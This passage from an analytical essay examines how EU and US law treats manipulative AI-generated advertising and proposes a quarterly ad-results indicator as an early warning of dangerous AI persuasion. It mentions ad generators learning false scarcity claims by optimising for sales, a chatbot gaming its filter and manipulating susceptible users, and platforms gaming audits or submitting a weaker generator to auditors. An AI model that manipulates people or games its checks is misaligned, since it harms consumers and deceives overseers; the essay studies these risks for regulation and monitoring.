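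Article 40(5) also lets companies ask the regulator to change a request because the data would reveal trade secrets. An audit of ads needs rejected drafts and conversion rates, but not the model's code or the auction formula. Individual shops may reasonably want to keep their drafts and rates from competitors, so the researcher could receive the data without the shops' names, or publish only averages over many advertisers.

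It is harder to stop a platform from gaming the audit. If a platform knows which judge the auditor uses, it can train its generator to satisfy that judge, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to satisfy its filter. Keeping the judge secret until the audit ends would help, but other researchers couldn't check the method until then. A platform might also treat known test accounts differently or supply incomplete data. In Paris, Alamercery acknowledged the problem of incomplete data and recommended comparing what platforms hand over with ad libraries, transparency reports and court documents. Auditors can also check the platform's file against records from volunteers' browsers. If the browsers recorded versions of the blanket ad that are missing from the file, the file is incomplete.

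## Applying the law on manipulation to automated ads

Suppose the blanket shop lets a platform's generator write its ads, and the generator is rewarded for sales. After a few months, most of the ads falsely claim that only forty blankets are left. The claim barely affects most people, but it works very well on people in debt, who fear missing the one blanket they can afford. Nobody at the shop or the platform chose to make the false claim or to target people in debt. The delivery system has no record of anyone's debts, but it has learned from past purchases who responds, and it shows those people the ad more often.

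A lender uses the same generator and gets similar ads, which claim that a loan offer ends tonight though it has been open for months. A blanket buyer spends €80, while a typical borrower takes out €1,000 and pays €600 in interest and fees. Some laws treat the blanket and loan ads alike, and others treat them very differently.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Two of the bans in the EU's AI Act, Articles 5(1)(a) and 5(1)(b), concern manipulation and have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on them two days later. According to the German regulator's page on the bans (Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*), the guidelines aren't binding and authorities have to assess each case separately.

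The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* break Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold.

| Condition | Blanket ad | Loan ad |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets or uses an AI system | Yes | Yes |
| The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, a false stock claim | Yes, a false deadline |
| The technique materially distorts people's behavior | Yes, if the false claim causes purchases | Yes, if the false deadline causes borrowing |
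| This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful | Probably |

The Commission explains that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without anyone intending it, so an automated ad isn't exempt just because no human chose its tactic. One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback during training. This is close to an ad system learning from sales to use false urgency.

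The Commission makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", but only if the provider took suitable steps to prevent and reduce any significant harm that was reasonably likely. A platform that never checked its ads would struggle to claim this exception, because in published experiments a chatbot trained on user ratings learned to manipulate the most susceptible users. The exception may not excuse outright falsehoods, since the Commission discusses it under manipulative techniques, not deceptive ones.

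The third condition is that the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The difference between persuasion and audience selection therefore matters legally. If the ad only reached people who would have bought the blanket anyway, it didn't distort their behavior, and the condition isn't met.

Suppose that among people in debt, 30 in 10,000 buy after seeing the false ad, 14 after an honest one and 10 with no ad. The false ad caused 20 purchases per 10,000 people, and 16 of those depended on the false claim, because an honest ad would have caused only four. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting the difference between the two ads' effects takes about 14,000 people per group. A regulator could hardly show people in debt a false ad to measure its effect, so it would need results that the platform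 already had. Weaker evidence might be enough, since the guidelines require only a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the distorted behavior and the harm.

The fourth condition is the hardest for the blanket ad to meet. Wasting €80 is worse for someone in debt, but the buyer does get a blanket, and EU law generally lets people return online purchases within 14 days. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the AI Act's highest fines. Its guidelines give the example of AI that manipulates people into substantial financial commitments, which fits the loan much better than the blanket. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* described the ban more broadly in February 2025, reporting that websites could no longer use AI to trick users into spending money. However, Article 5(1)(a) also counts significant harm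 to a "group of persons", so a regulator could try adding up the losses of thousands of blanket buyers, though it isn't clear that a court would accept this.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if they distort behavior and significant harm is likely. It doesn't require deception, so even a true claim could violate it. The law firm DAC Beachcroft gives an example close to the lender's case, in which an algorithm targets ads for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes, whose despair may make them susceptible. The firm adds that intent isn't strictly necessary. But an authority would have to show that the ad worked because people were in debt, which is difficult when the software selected those people only by how they responded.

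According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission doesn't consider ads that use AI to match people's preferences inherently manipulative if they comply with Article 5, data protection law, consumer law and the DSA. The shop couldn't rely on this, because its stock claim breaks consumer law. But it would violate the AI Act only if it met all the conditions of one of the two bans.

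### Consumer law and the rules for platforms

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. It applies to anyone who sells to consumers in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out the directive's main tests, which a new proposal would largely carry over. A practice is misleading if it gives false information about certain features of a product and that information is likely to lead the average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Availability is one of those features, so the false blanket ad is illegal even if the purchase was €80 and nobody who saw the ad was in debt.

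Good faith is no defense here either. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader took proper care. The case involved an Austrian travel agency whose brochures promised exclusive access to certain hotels, which was false because the hotels had broken their contracts with the agency. A shop that didn't know what its ad generator had written would be in a weaker position than the agency, since it could have read the ad and checked its own stock.

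The directive can also cover true statements that mislead, such as "only forty left" when a large delivery is due on Friday.

The directive protects people less when the claim is true and fair but the software aims it at those who can't resist it. It defines vulnerable consumers by "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity" (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), which doesn't obviously include debt. Separate rules on aggressive selling cover exploiting a serious misfortune, but only if the trader knows about it, and neither the shop nor the platform knows who is in debt.

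The DSA doesn't fill this gap. Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but it excludes practices that the 2005 directive or data protection law already covers, including most misleading ads. The DSA also bans platforms from using profiling to show ads to people they are reasonably certain are minors, and from targeting ads with sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. Data on financial trouble doesn't count as sensitive. Labelling someone a compulsive shopper might create health data, but a system can learn who clicks without using that label.

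### The Digital Fairness Act in December 2026

The Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions on it. Legal 500's *Inside The EU's Planned Digital Fairness Act* (2026), written before the text came out, gives the end of 2028 as the earliest likely date for it to enter into force. The proposal then allows businesses 12 months to prepare, so on this estimate the rules wouldn't apply before late 2029.

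The proposal would treat the shop's false claim more strictly than current law does. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act In Focus* (2026), from an Irish law firm, explains that false scarcity claims such as "Only 1 left" would join a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. A regulator would then need to show only that the claim was false, not that it was likely to change anyone's decision. The entry belongs to the rules on the design of websites and apps, so lawyers may dispute whether it covers the text of an ad on someone else's platform. The Commission could also add new practices to the blacklist without new legislation. That would help against software that keeps finding new tactics, although the software can change its ads in a day, faster than the Commission can update the list.

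People in debt would gain less. The Commission's 2024 review of its consumer laws listed targeted ads that exploit "personal problems, financial challenges or negative mental states" among the main problems, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Consults On Digital Fairness Act*. The Commission's impact assessment for the new law preferred a general ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities. But Article 12, the proposal's article on personalized advertising, doesn't include that ban. It mostly extends the DSA's rules on minors and sensitive data from platforms to other businesses.

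The proposal widens the definition of vulnerability to include "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which could cover serious debt. If it does, a court would judge an ad that mainly affects people in serious debt by its effect on the average person in that position, provided the trader could reasonably have foreseen the vulnerability. The case against the lender would be fairly easy to make, because a lender should expect many of its customers to be in debt. A blanket shop could argue that it had no reason to expect this of its customers.

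The Commission would also be able to investigate the largest cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, but only when the harm reaches at least two thirds of member states and the company isn't small or medium-sized. National courts and authorities could order traders to disclose how their interfaces are designed and what effect they have. If that power extends to ad tests, a regulator could obtain the comparison of the false blanket ad with the honest one.

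### Political ads

If the generator wrote campaign ads instead, a different EU law would apply. The regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, requires every political ad to carry a label and a notice naming who paid for it. An online platform may use personal data to target or deliver these ads only if it collected the data directly from the person and that person explicitly consented to its use for political advertising specifically. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, including political opinions, even with consent.

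This law regulates the system that delivers ads, while the others mostly regulate the ad or the interface. It covers automated methods that use personal data to increase an ad's reach, even if the campaign never asked for a particular audience. It has much less effect on the system that generates the ads, which could still learn from overall results which slogans work best.

Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU, almost a year before Meta stopped. Google objected that the definition of a political ad was too broad to apply reliably at scale, since it can include ads about public issues as well as candidates. With both companies out of the market, neither one's ad system should be learning from paid political campaigns in the EU. Unpaid posts aren't affected, but charities and small parties have lost an inexpensive way to reach voters.

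### The United States

American law has no equivalent of Article 5. The main federal tool is the FTC Act of 1914, which bans deceptive and unfair practices.

The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. If an ad targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC doesn't need to prove intent. The false blanket ad and the false loan deadline would both count as deceptive.

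To act against a true claim that exploits people in debt, the FTC would have to show that it is unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, so it could add up the losses of blanket buyers more easily than an EU authority could under the AI Act. The hard part would be showing that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury. A company would argue that anyone can scroll past an ad, and the FTC would have to show that the software had singled out people who in practice couldn't.

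Kopp counts more than a hundred AI laws in over three dozen states by early 2026, and finds that none is mainly about AI-driven advertising. They cover subjects such as companion chatbots, synthetic performers, and automated decisions on jobs and loans. A 2025 Texas law does address manipulation by AI, but only when someone deliberately builds or uses a system to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It wouldn't cover the blanket generator, which involves neither that intent nor those harms.

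A general consumer law that New York enacted in December 2025 may be more useful. It lets the state's attorney general act against "abusive" practices, which include taking unreasonable advantage of people's inability to protect their own interests. That description fits true but exploitative ads fairly well, although a court would still have to decide whether software can take unreasonable advantage of people its owner knows nothing about.

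Platforms have a further defense in the US. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, generally protects them from liability for content that someone else provides. If the shop typed "only forty left" and Meta merely displayed it, the protection is strong. But it doesn't cover content that the platform created or developed, even in part. If the shop uploaded a photograph and Meta's generator invented the number forty, the claim seems to have come from Meta.

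Most real cases will fall between these two. The generator might turn the shop's "limited stock" into "only forty left", and the shop might approve the change without reading it. In a 2008 case about a housing website, a federal appeals court held that a site loses its Section 230 protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. Changing the claim to "only forty left" would seem to do that, whereas correcting the shop's spelling wouldn't. In June 2024 the judge in Andrew Forrest's lawsuit over scam ads refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, partly because the parties disputed whether Meta's ad tools were neutral or had contributed to the content. Appeals courts don't appear to have settled the question for ads written by AI.

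### Who is liable

The shop is the easiest to hold responsible. It is the trader under EU consumer law and the advertiser under American law, and the claim is about its own stock. It also knows the least about what happened, since it can't see the other advertisers' results that shaped the generator or find out that the ad reached mostly people in debt.

Unlike the shop, the platform doesn't know how many blankets are in the storeroom, but it chose the generator's reward and has the results. Under the AI Act, the platform would be the generator's "provider" and the shop its "deployer", and each must respect the bans within its own responsibilities. In the US, the FTC can hold an advertising agency liable if it took part in making a deceptive ad and knew, or should have known, that the ad was deceptive. A platform that writes the ad does an agency's work. It could argue that it had no way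 of knowing the stock figure, but it could have known that its generator tended to invent such figures.

A company that only supplied the underlying language model is less directly involved, because it didn't set the reward or see the sales. In the EU, it may have separate duties, including some on harmful manipulation under the code of practice for general-purpose models. It would share more of the blame if it had sold the model as a tool for increasing sales and knew that the model produced false claims.

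It would make sense to divide liability by what each company could have checked. The shop would answer for facts about its product, and the platform for who sees the ads and how the generator changes. The Digital Fairness Act would partly do this. According to William Fry, a trader held liable could seek to recover its losses from business partners whose conduct contributed to the breach. That right would be of little practical use to a small shop, which would have to pursue Meta for the money.

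### Proposals for new rules

One proposal is to ban certain rewards, as in the Center for Digital Democracy's call to outlaw the closed measurement loop for children. A ban would address the cause directly and would apply even if nobody could prove that a particular ad was manipulative. But a generator that can't learn from children's purchases may still learn from those of 19-year-olds, who respond to many of the same things. If lawmakers banned only conversions as a reward, platforms could use clicks or viewing time instead, and those might encourage worse ads. A milder alternative, suggested by Baidu's Interactor, is to require that the reward penalize claims the advertiser's own page doesn't support.

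Limits on personal targeting are more popular with lawmakers, and they would stop the software from targeting people in debt, but not necessarily from choosing the pressuring ad. In the earlier example with compulsive shoppers, the pressuring ad sold more than the calm one even without targeting. A platform that had to show everyone the same ad would therefore still pick the pressuring one, and ordinary shoppers would see it too. Targeting limits work better alongside some check on the ads themselves.

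Kopp argues that rules about data don't address the problem. Privacy law mostly governs the records a company holds about an identifiable person, but an ad system can classify someone instantly and act on the result without keeping a record. The patterns it uses may come from millions of other people, so deleting one child's data barely weakens it. She wants the law to limit what AI systems may do to minors, not only what data they may hold. Her diagnosis closely fits the blanket case, where the delivery system found people in debt without recording any debts. Her remedy would be harder to write into law, because legislators would have to define which uses of a prediction are forbidden, and a platform must have some idea who is a minor before it can treat minors differently. The Digital Fairness Act avoids the second problem by not requiring companies to collect extra data on age or vulnerability,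 but this also lets them avoid finding out which users are young or vulnerable.

A duty to test and keep records looks like the most practical first step. A platform would have to save each version of the generator, its reward and a sample of its ads, and regularly compare early and recent ads for false claims, returns and complaints. It would also have to run holdout tests for groups that may be vulnerable. Lawmakers would not have to decide in advance where persuasion becomes manipulation. The duty would also make existing laws much easier to enforce, because an order to disclose evidence is useless if the evidence is gone, as some of it was in Forrest's case.

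Companies can comply with such a duty only on paper. A platform could run tests too small to detect a problem, or choose vulnerable groups in which it expects to find none. Regulators would have to set minimum sample sizes and choose some of the groups themselves.

### Objections

Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission in 2025 that existing EU law already deals with the harms the new act is meant to address (Goutbeek, 2025, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*). They are right about the false blanket ad, which is illegal in the EU and the US, whoever or whatever wrote it. But existing law deals poorly with a true ad that software has learned to aim at people who can't afford to respond, and the proposal does only a little about that.

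A broader objection is that advertising is meant to persuade. The Commission accepts this, and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* reports that the bans don't cover "lawful persuasion", such as personalized recommendations that rely on transparent algorithms and on preferences users can control. In the US, the constitution also protects truthful commercial speech, so a law against ads that are merely too effective probably wouldn't survive. This is a good reason not to ban persuasive ads in general, but a much weaker argument against making platforms test for harm or against banning ads that exploit a specific weakness such as debt.

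Others point out that the harm to any one person is usually small. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's impact assessment, which estimates that its proposals could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, or about €30 per EU resident. That estimate includes the value of lost time and covers everything from hidden fees to subscription traps, so manipulative ads account for only part of it. But the average is misleading if the losses fall mainly on a few people. If 2% of residents bore all of them, they would lose about €1,500 each. Nobody knows how concentrated the losses from optimized ads are, which is another argument for testing vulnerable groups separately.

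The most serious practical objection is the cost to small firms. The blanket shop can't run holdouts or hire a lawyer to read 300 ads. The AI Act makes some allowance for small and medium-sized firms by setting their maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower, while for larger firms it is whichever is higher. A shop with a turnover of €500,000 would face at most €35,000, but that could still ruin it. Testing duties should therefore fall on the platform, which can spread the cost over millions of advertisers. Large platforms might pass on the cost. They might also find it easier to bear than a start-up that sells a competing generator would. A threshold based on how many people see a system's ads would exempt the start-up until its ads reached enough people to do much harm.

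## Judging ad results as a warning sign of dangerous AI persuasion

Consumer law deals with losses like a wasted €80 or an expensive loan, but some researchers worry about AI that could persuade millions of people to give up their savings, refuse a vaccine or back a coup. If ad systems are getting better at changing what people do, researchers might detect that ability in their results before anyone uses it for something more harmful than advertising.

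### What would count as dangerous

AI persuasion is dangerous if it can reliably move large numbers of people to act against their own interests on high-stakes matters, such as votes, health or life savings. OpenAI once set a much higher bar for "critical" risk, its most serious level. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the definition, under which a model was critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model that could do this to one adult in ten would fall far short of that bar but could still decide most elections.

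The danger is easier to define by its results than by the technique. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI deception, suggests there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. It also discusses a definition that counts a system as deceptive whenever its output is false or leaves people with false beliefs, even if the system has no intentions. That definition suits software such as an ad generator.

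The typical Facebook campaign adds about two buyers per 10,000 people, which is far from dangerous. Changes in that number over time are a better warning sign than its level.

### Where the worry comes from

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) set out an early version of the concern. His list of tools includes "analyzers", which test messages and study audiences, and "feeders", which choose what people see. An ad platform does both. He expected such tools to improve gradually and defenses to improve too, leaving society somewhat, but not dramatically, worse at working out what is true. He thought even that could be serious, because it would make other problems harder to notice and solve. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools would matter more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

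One of his reasons applies directly to advertising. Propagandists used to learn slowly from unreliable signals, while software can learn constantly from a whole population.

Later writing on AI risk emphasized long relationships more. People who let strangers talk them into harmful decisions would have fared badly throughout human history, which gives us some reason to expect that brief messages from an untrusted source won't work very well. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but gaining it takes many hours of personal attention, which AI could supply cheaply.

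*Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes how AI persuasion might move from shopping to politics. An AI companion recommends a restaurant that has paid for the mention. Later it asks the same user about a political debate and steers the conversation toward doubts about one candidate. Companion chatbots were already popular by then. Xiaoice had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. Its designers optimized it for long conversations, and it averaged 23 turns per session, compared with nine when people text each other. Burtell and Woodside fear that highly persuasive AI could eventually contribute to people losing control of their own future. They consider bans, labels, truthful AI and legal remedies, and conclude that none would be completely effective. Their paper discusses what could happen but doesn't test how persuasive such a companion would be.

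Nobody appears to have proposed in any detail using ad results as an early warning, or to have argued against it. The closest suggestion in discussions of AI risk is to track how well propaganda works from year to year. Any case for or against using ads must draw on evidence collected for other purposes.

### How AI developers treat persuasion

OpenAI's first safety framework, published as a beta, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, along with cyberattacks, model autonomy, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. Each risk was graded from low to critical. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped evaluating models specifically for persuasion, although its recent models had reached "medium", as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported.

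Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion didn't fit the criteria, but not which ones it failed. Severity is a likely candidate, and so is the last criterion, because changed opinions often fade, as they did in the experiments with AI persuaders.

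OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The limits on campaigning are useful against propaganda, but they don't apply to ads for ordinary products.

Some critics objected to the change. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. Mowshowitz agreed that parts of the problem need a response from society, but thought OpenAI should still track it.

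Another change may matter more for advertising. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). Under OpenAI's text, a fine-tuned version of a model below its "high" risk threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capabilities have increased significantly. An ad generator trained on sales is a fine-tuned model, and persuasion isn't among the capabilities OpenAI tracks.

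In May 2026, OpenAI addressed persuasion again, in a weaker form, in a separate document called the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026). It published the document to show how it meets new legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" as a systemic risk, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, such as cyberattacks, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

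The document's definition of severe harm also fits advertising badly. It includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. If manipulative ads cost 50 million people $20 each, the total would be $1 billion, but few people would call that one incident.

The EU code has had some effect on what companies list. Fortune reported that some members of the European Parliament worried the draft code made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. By November 2025, a developer's framework hosted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, listed harmful manipulation as one of its four primary risks. But listing a risk is much easier than measuring it, as OpenAI's missing tiers show.

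Google went further in September 2025, announcing a "critical capability level" for manipulation, the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). A model reaches this level if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of interactions with the model. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company also has a set of tests for this that includes human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

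The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* could still miss an ad system that learns to manipulate people. It covers frontier models, and many ad generators are much smaller. Google treats manipulation as misuse, in which a "threat actor" uses the model to cause harm, but there is no such actor when a generator becomes manipulative because manipulation increases sales. Google also reassesses a later version of a model only if its capabilities have improved significantly, which it judges partly by general benchmarks. Training on sales could make a generator more persuasive without raising those scores.

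The April 2026 version introduced lower "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks earlier. Google set them for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation, though it may add more. An indicator based on ads could help fill that gap.

### Why ads might give an early warning

Advertisers have a strong reason to use any new persuasive ability as soon as it exists. Burtell and Woodside put world spending on advertising at more than $700 billion in 2021, about 0.75% of the world economy. A company that found a reliably better way to sell could profit within weeks, whereas someone who wanted to swing an election might have to wait years for the next one.

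Ad results also measure what people do, such as buying a product, whereas a survey can easily pick up a new opinion that never affects anyone's behavior. Burtell and Woodside distinguish opinions, the answers people usually give to a question, from attitudes, which are inclinations to approach or avoid something. They think changed attitudes are more dangerous because they are closer to how people act.

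Ad platforms have data that AI developers may find hard to replace with simulations. Researchers at Meta trained an AI to play the strategy game Diplomacy against copies of itself, and it did extremely badly when it played alongside bots trained on human games. This suggests that AI needs some human data to learn how to deal with people. If so, persuasive ability might develop early in systems that receive billions of human responses.

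Finally, a platform can compare each month's ads with the previous month's indefinitely, while a developer usually tests a model around its release. If OpenAI is right that manipulation is best caught by monitoring models in use, ad results are one of the few places where that monitoring could be quantitative.

### Why ads might mislead

Clicks and recorded sales can both rise sharply without the ads becoming more persuasive. Even if the ads do cause more sales, the increase might come from clearer product information, which is good for customers.

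The stakes are also low, and persuading someone to choose one blanket over another is far easier than persuading them to give up their savings. In the e-book experiment, chatbots moved many people from one book to another without making them any less willing to take a dollar instead of the book. A system could become very good at this kind of steering and still be harmless on anything people care about.

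There is also some evidence that skill at getting people to act does not carry over to changing their beliefs. In the petition experiments, the chatbots that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, so a generator trained on purchases might be of little use to a propagandist trying to change people's minds.

Competition can hide a real gain in ad effectiveness. Suppose 1,000 people will each buy one blanket from one of two shops. If both shops advertise, each sells 500. A shop that stopped advertising would sell 475, so its ads are worth 25 sales. Now both shops get a generator that makes their ads twice as effective. Each still sells 500, but a shop that stopped advertising would now sell only 450. A holdout experiment would show that the effect of its ads had doubled, even though neither shop's sales nor the industry's had changed.

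A worse problem is that dangerous persuasion might appear outside advertising first. In *Can AI persuade us?*, a University of Bath article from April 2026, Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan point out that language models can respond in real time and adapt to conversational cues, so persuasion is no longer limited to static messages. A companion chatbot could become very influential over months of conversation while banner ads became no more effective. Persuasion also doesn't need a commercial goal. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's chatbot, LaMDA, was sentient. Google had never intended this, and it would not have shown up in sales figures.

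We would therefore learn much more from a warning in ad results than from the lack of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI has a 5% chance of becoming dangerously persuasive within a few years, and that ad results would give a warning beforehand 40% of the time if it does and a false warning 4% of the time if it doesn't. A warning would then raise the probability of danger from 5% to 34%, but the lack of one would lower it only to 3%.

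### Comparing the possible measures

A useful measure should be hard to raise without better persuasion, and someone outside the company should be able to check it.

| Measure | What could raise it falsely | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ad revenue | More users, more ads per user, higher prices | Everyone, in quarterly results |
| Return per dollar of ad spending | Likelier buyers, higher product prices, new rules for crediting sales | Each advertiser for its own ads; the public when a platform publishes an average |
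| Click-through rate | Curiosity, larger ads, people who click a lot | Each advertiser for its own ads; the platform for all |
| Incremental effect per impression at a fixed audience | Better products, lower prices, clearer information, a change in the season | The platform; advertisers who run holdouts |
| Advantage over human-written ads | Weak or hurried human writers, more AI versions to choose from | Whoever runs the test |
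| Transfer to new products | New products that resemble the old ones | The platform; outsiders who can use the generator |
| Transfer to beliefs | Participants who guess what the researchers want, effects that fade in days | Anyone who can use the generator and pay for a survey |

Public figures are the least informative. Meta claims that advertisers earn an average of $4.13 for every dollar they spend on its ads, up 25% since 2022, but this return can rise without the ads becoming more persuasive. If a shop raised the price of its blankets from $80 to $100 and still sold as many per ad dollar, its return would rise by the same 25%. The return could also rise that much if the shop's ads reached people who were already more likely to buy.

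Comparing the generator's ads with ads by human writers is more useful, but the human baseline can change. Writers may start using AI themselves, or a company may save its best writers for other work. An old version of the generator is a steadier baseline because it never changes.

Testing whether a system that has learned to sell products can also change people's beliefs comes closest to measuring the danger, and outsiders can run these tests. However, the tests rely on paid volunteers, and someone has to decide when to run them, so they work best as a follow-up to a measure that runs all the time.

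### An indicator a platform could run

The most promising single number is the effect of a platform's current ads divided by the effect of ads from a frozen copy of its generator, for new products and a fixed audience. A platform the size of Meta could produce it every quarter as follows:

1. Save a complete copy of today's generator and never train it again.
2. Each quarter, have an outside auditor choose 500 products at random from those that went on sale after the current generator's last training. Their sellers get free ads in return for taking part.
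3. Give both generators the same photograph and facts about each product, and let each write one ad.
4. Randomly divide 30 million people into three equal groups. One sees the frozen generator's ads, one sees the current generator's ads, and the holdout sees neither. Each product gets 20,000 people per group.
5. Keep the mix of ages, countries and past buying habits the same every quarter. Use settings that stop the delivery system from looking for likely buyers, and show each ad three times.
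6. Count every purchase for 28 days and subtract the holdout's rate from the rate in each of the other groups.
7. Publish both effects and their ratio, with margins of error.

The season and the economy affect all three groups equally, so their effects mostly cancel out in the ratio. Any tendency for new products to sell better than old ones mostly cancels out too.

The alarm should go off at a ratio of 2, when the current ads cause at least twice as many extra purchases as the frozen generator's ads. If the products sell like those in a typical Facebook experiment, 40 people in 10,000 would buy without seeing an ad, and 42 would buy after seeing the frozen generator's ad. The alarm would go off if 44 or more bought after seeing the current ads.

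With 10 million people per group, a generator that hadn't improved would set off the alarm by chance about once in 30,000 quarters. If the effect had truly doubled, the alarm would go off half the time in any one quarter and about 94% of the time within a year. If the effect had grown to two and a half times its earlier size, the chance would be 98% in a single quarter. Differences between products would add some noise to these figures.

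Doubling is a judgment call, but it is well above the 6.7% increase in clicks from AdLlama's training on results. It would take about eleven gains of that size in a row to double a rate. An alarm would therefore mean either that improvements had been compounding for a long time or that something had changed suddenly, and no published system has shown either. A lower threshold, such as 1.2 times, would warn earlier, but it would need about 42 million people per group to be reliable and might be triggered by ordinary improvements in ad writing.

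The cost is negligible for a company of Meta's size. Showing an ad three times to each person in two groups of 10 million takes 60 million impressions, which cost $600,000 a quarter at $10 per 1,000.

An alarm wouldn't show that the generator was dangerous. Four extra buyers in 10,000 instead of two is still a tiny effect, and the auditor has to find out what caused the change. She should first check whether the frozen generator's ads have become less effective, perhaps because people have grown tired of their style. If their effect has fallen from two extra buyers to one while the current ads' effect is still two, the ratio has doubled without any gain in persuasion. She should then read a sample of both sets of ads and compare returns and complaints, in case the new ads just describe the products better.

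If those checks don't explain the rise, the current and frozen generators should both write short messages on political and health questions for survey volunteers. With about 10,000 people per group, a survey could detect a one-point difference on a 100-point scale, if answers have a standard deviation of 25 points. If the current generator is no more persuasive than the frozen one, it has probably learned something specific to shopping. If it is clearly more persuasive, the company should stop retraining it on sales and give it the same manipulation tests as a frontier model, whatever its size.

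A platform could cheat by submitting a less persuasive generator for testing than the one it uses for paying customers. The auditor should request ads through ordinary advertiser accounts and check that they resemble the test ads. The auditor also needs the platform's purchase counts, which European researchers can request but have found very hard to get.

The same design could work for chatbots that sell. A company would randomly give some shoppers its current sales agent, some a frozen copy, and some an ordinary product page. OpenAI already collects most of the data needed, so it could start with fairly little extra work. In experiments, conversations have been much more persuasive than short messages, so this version would probably give the earlier warning.
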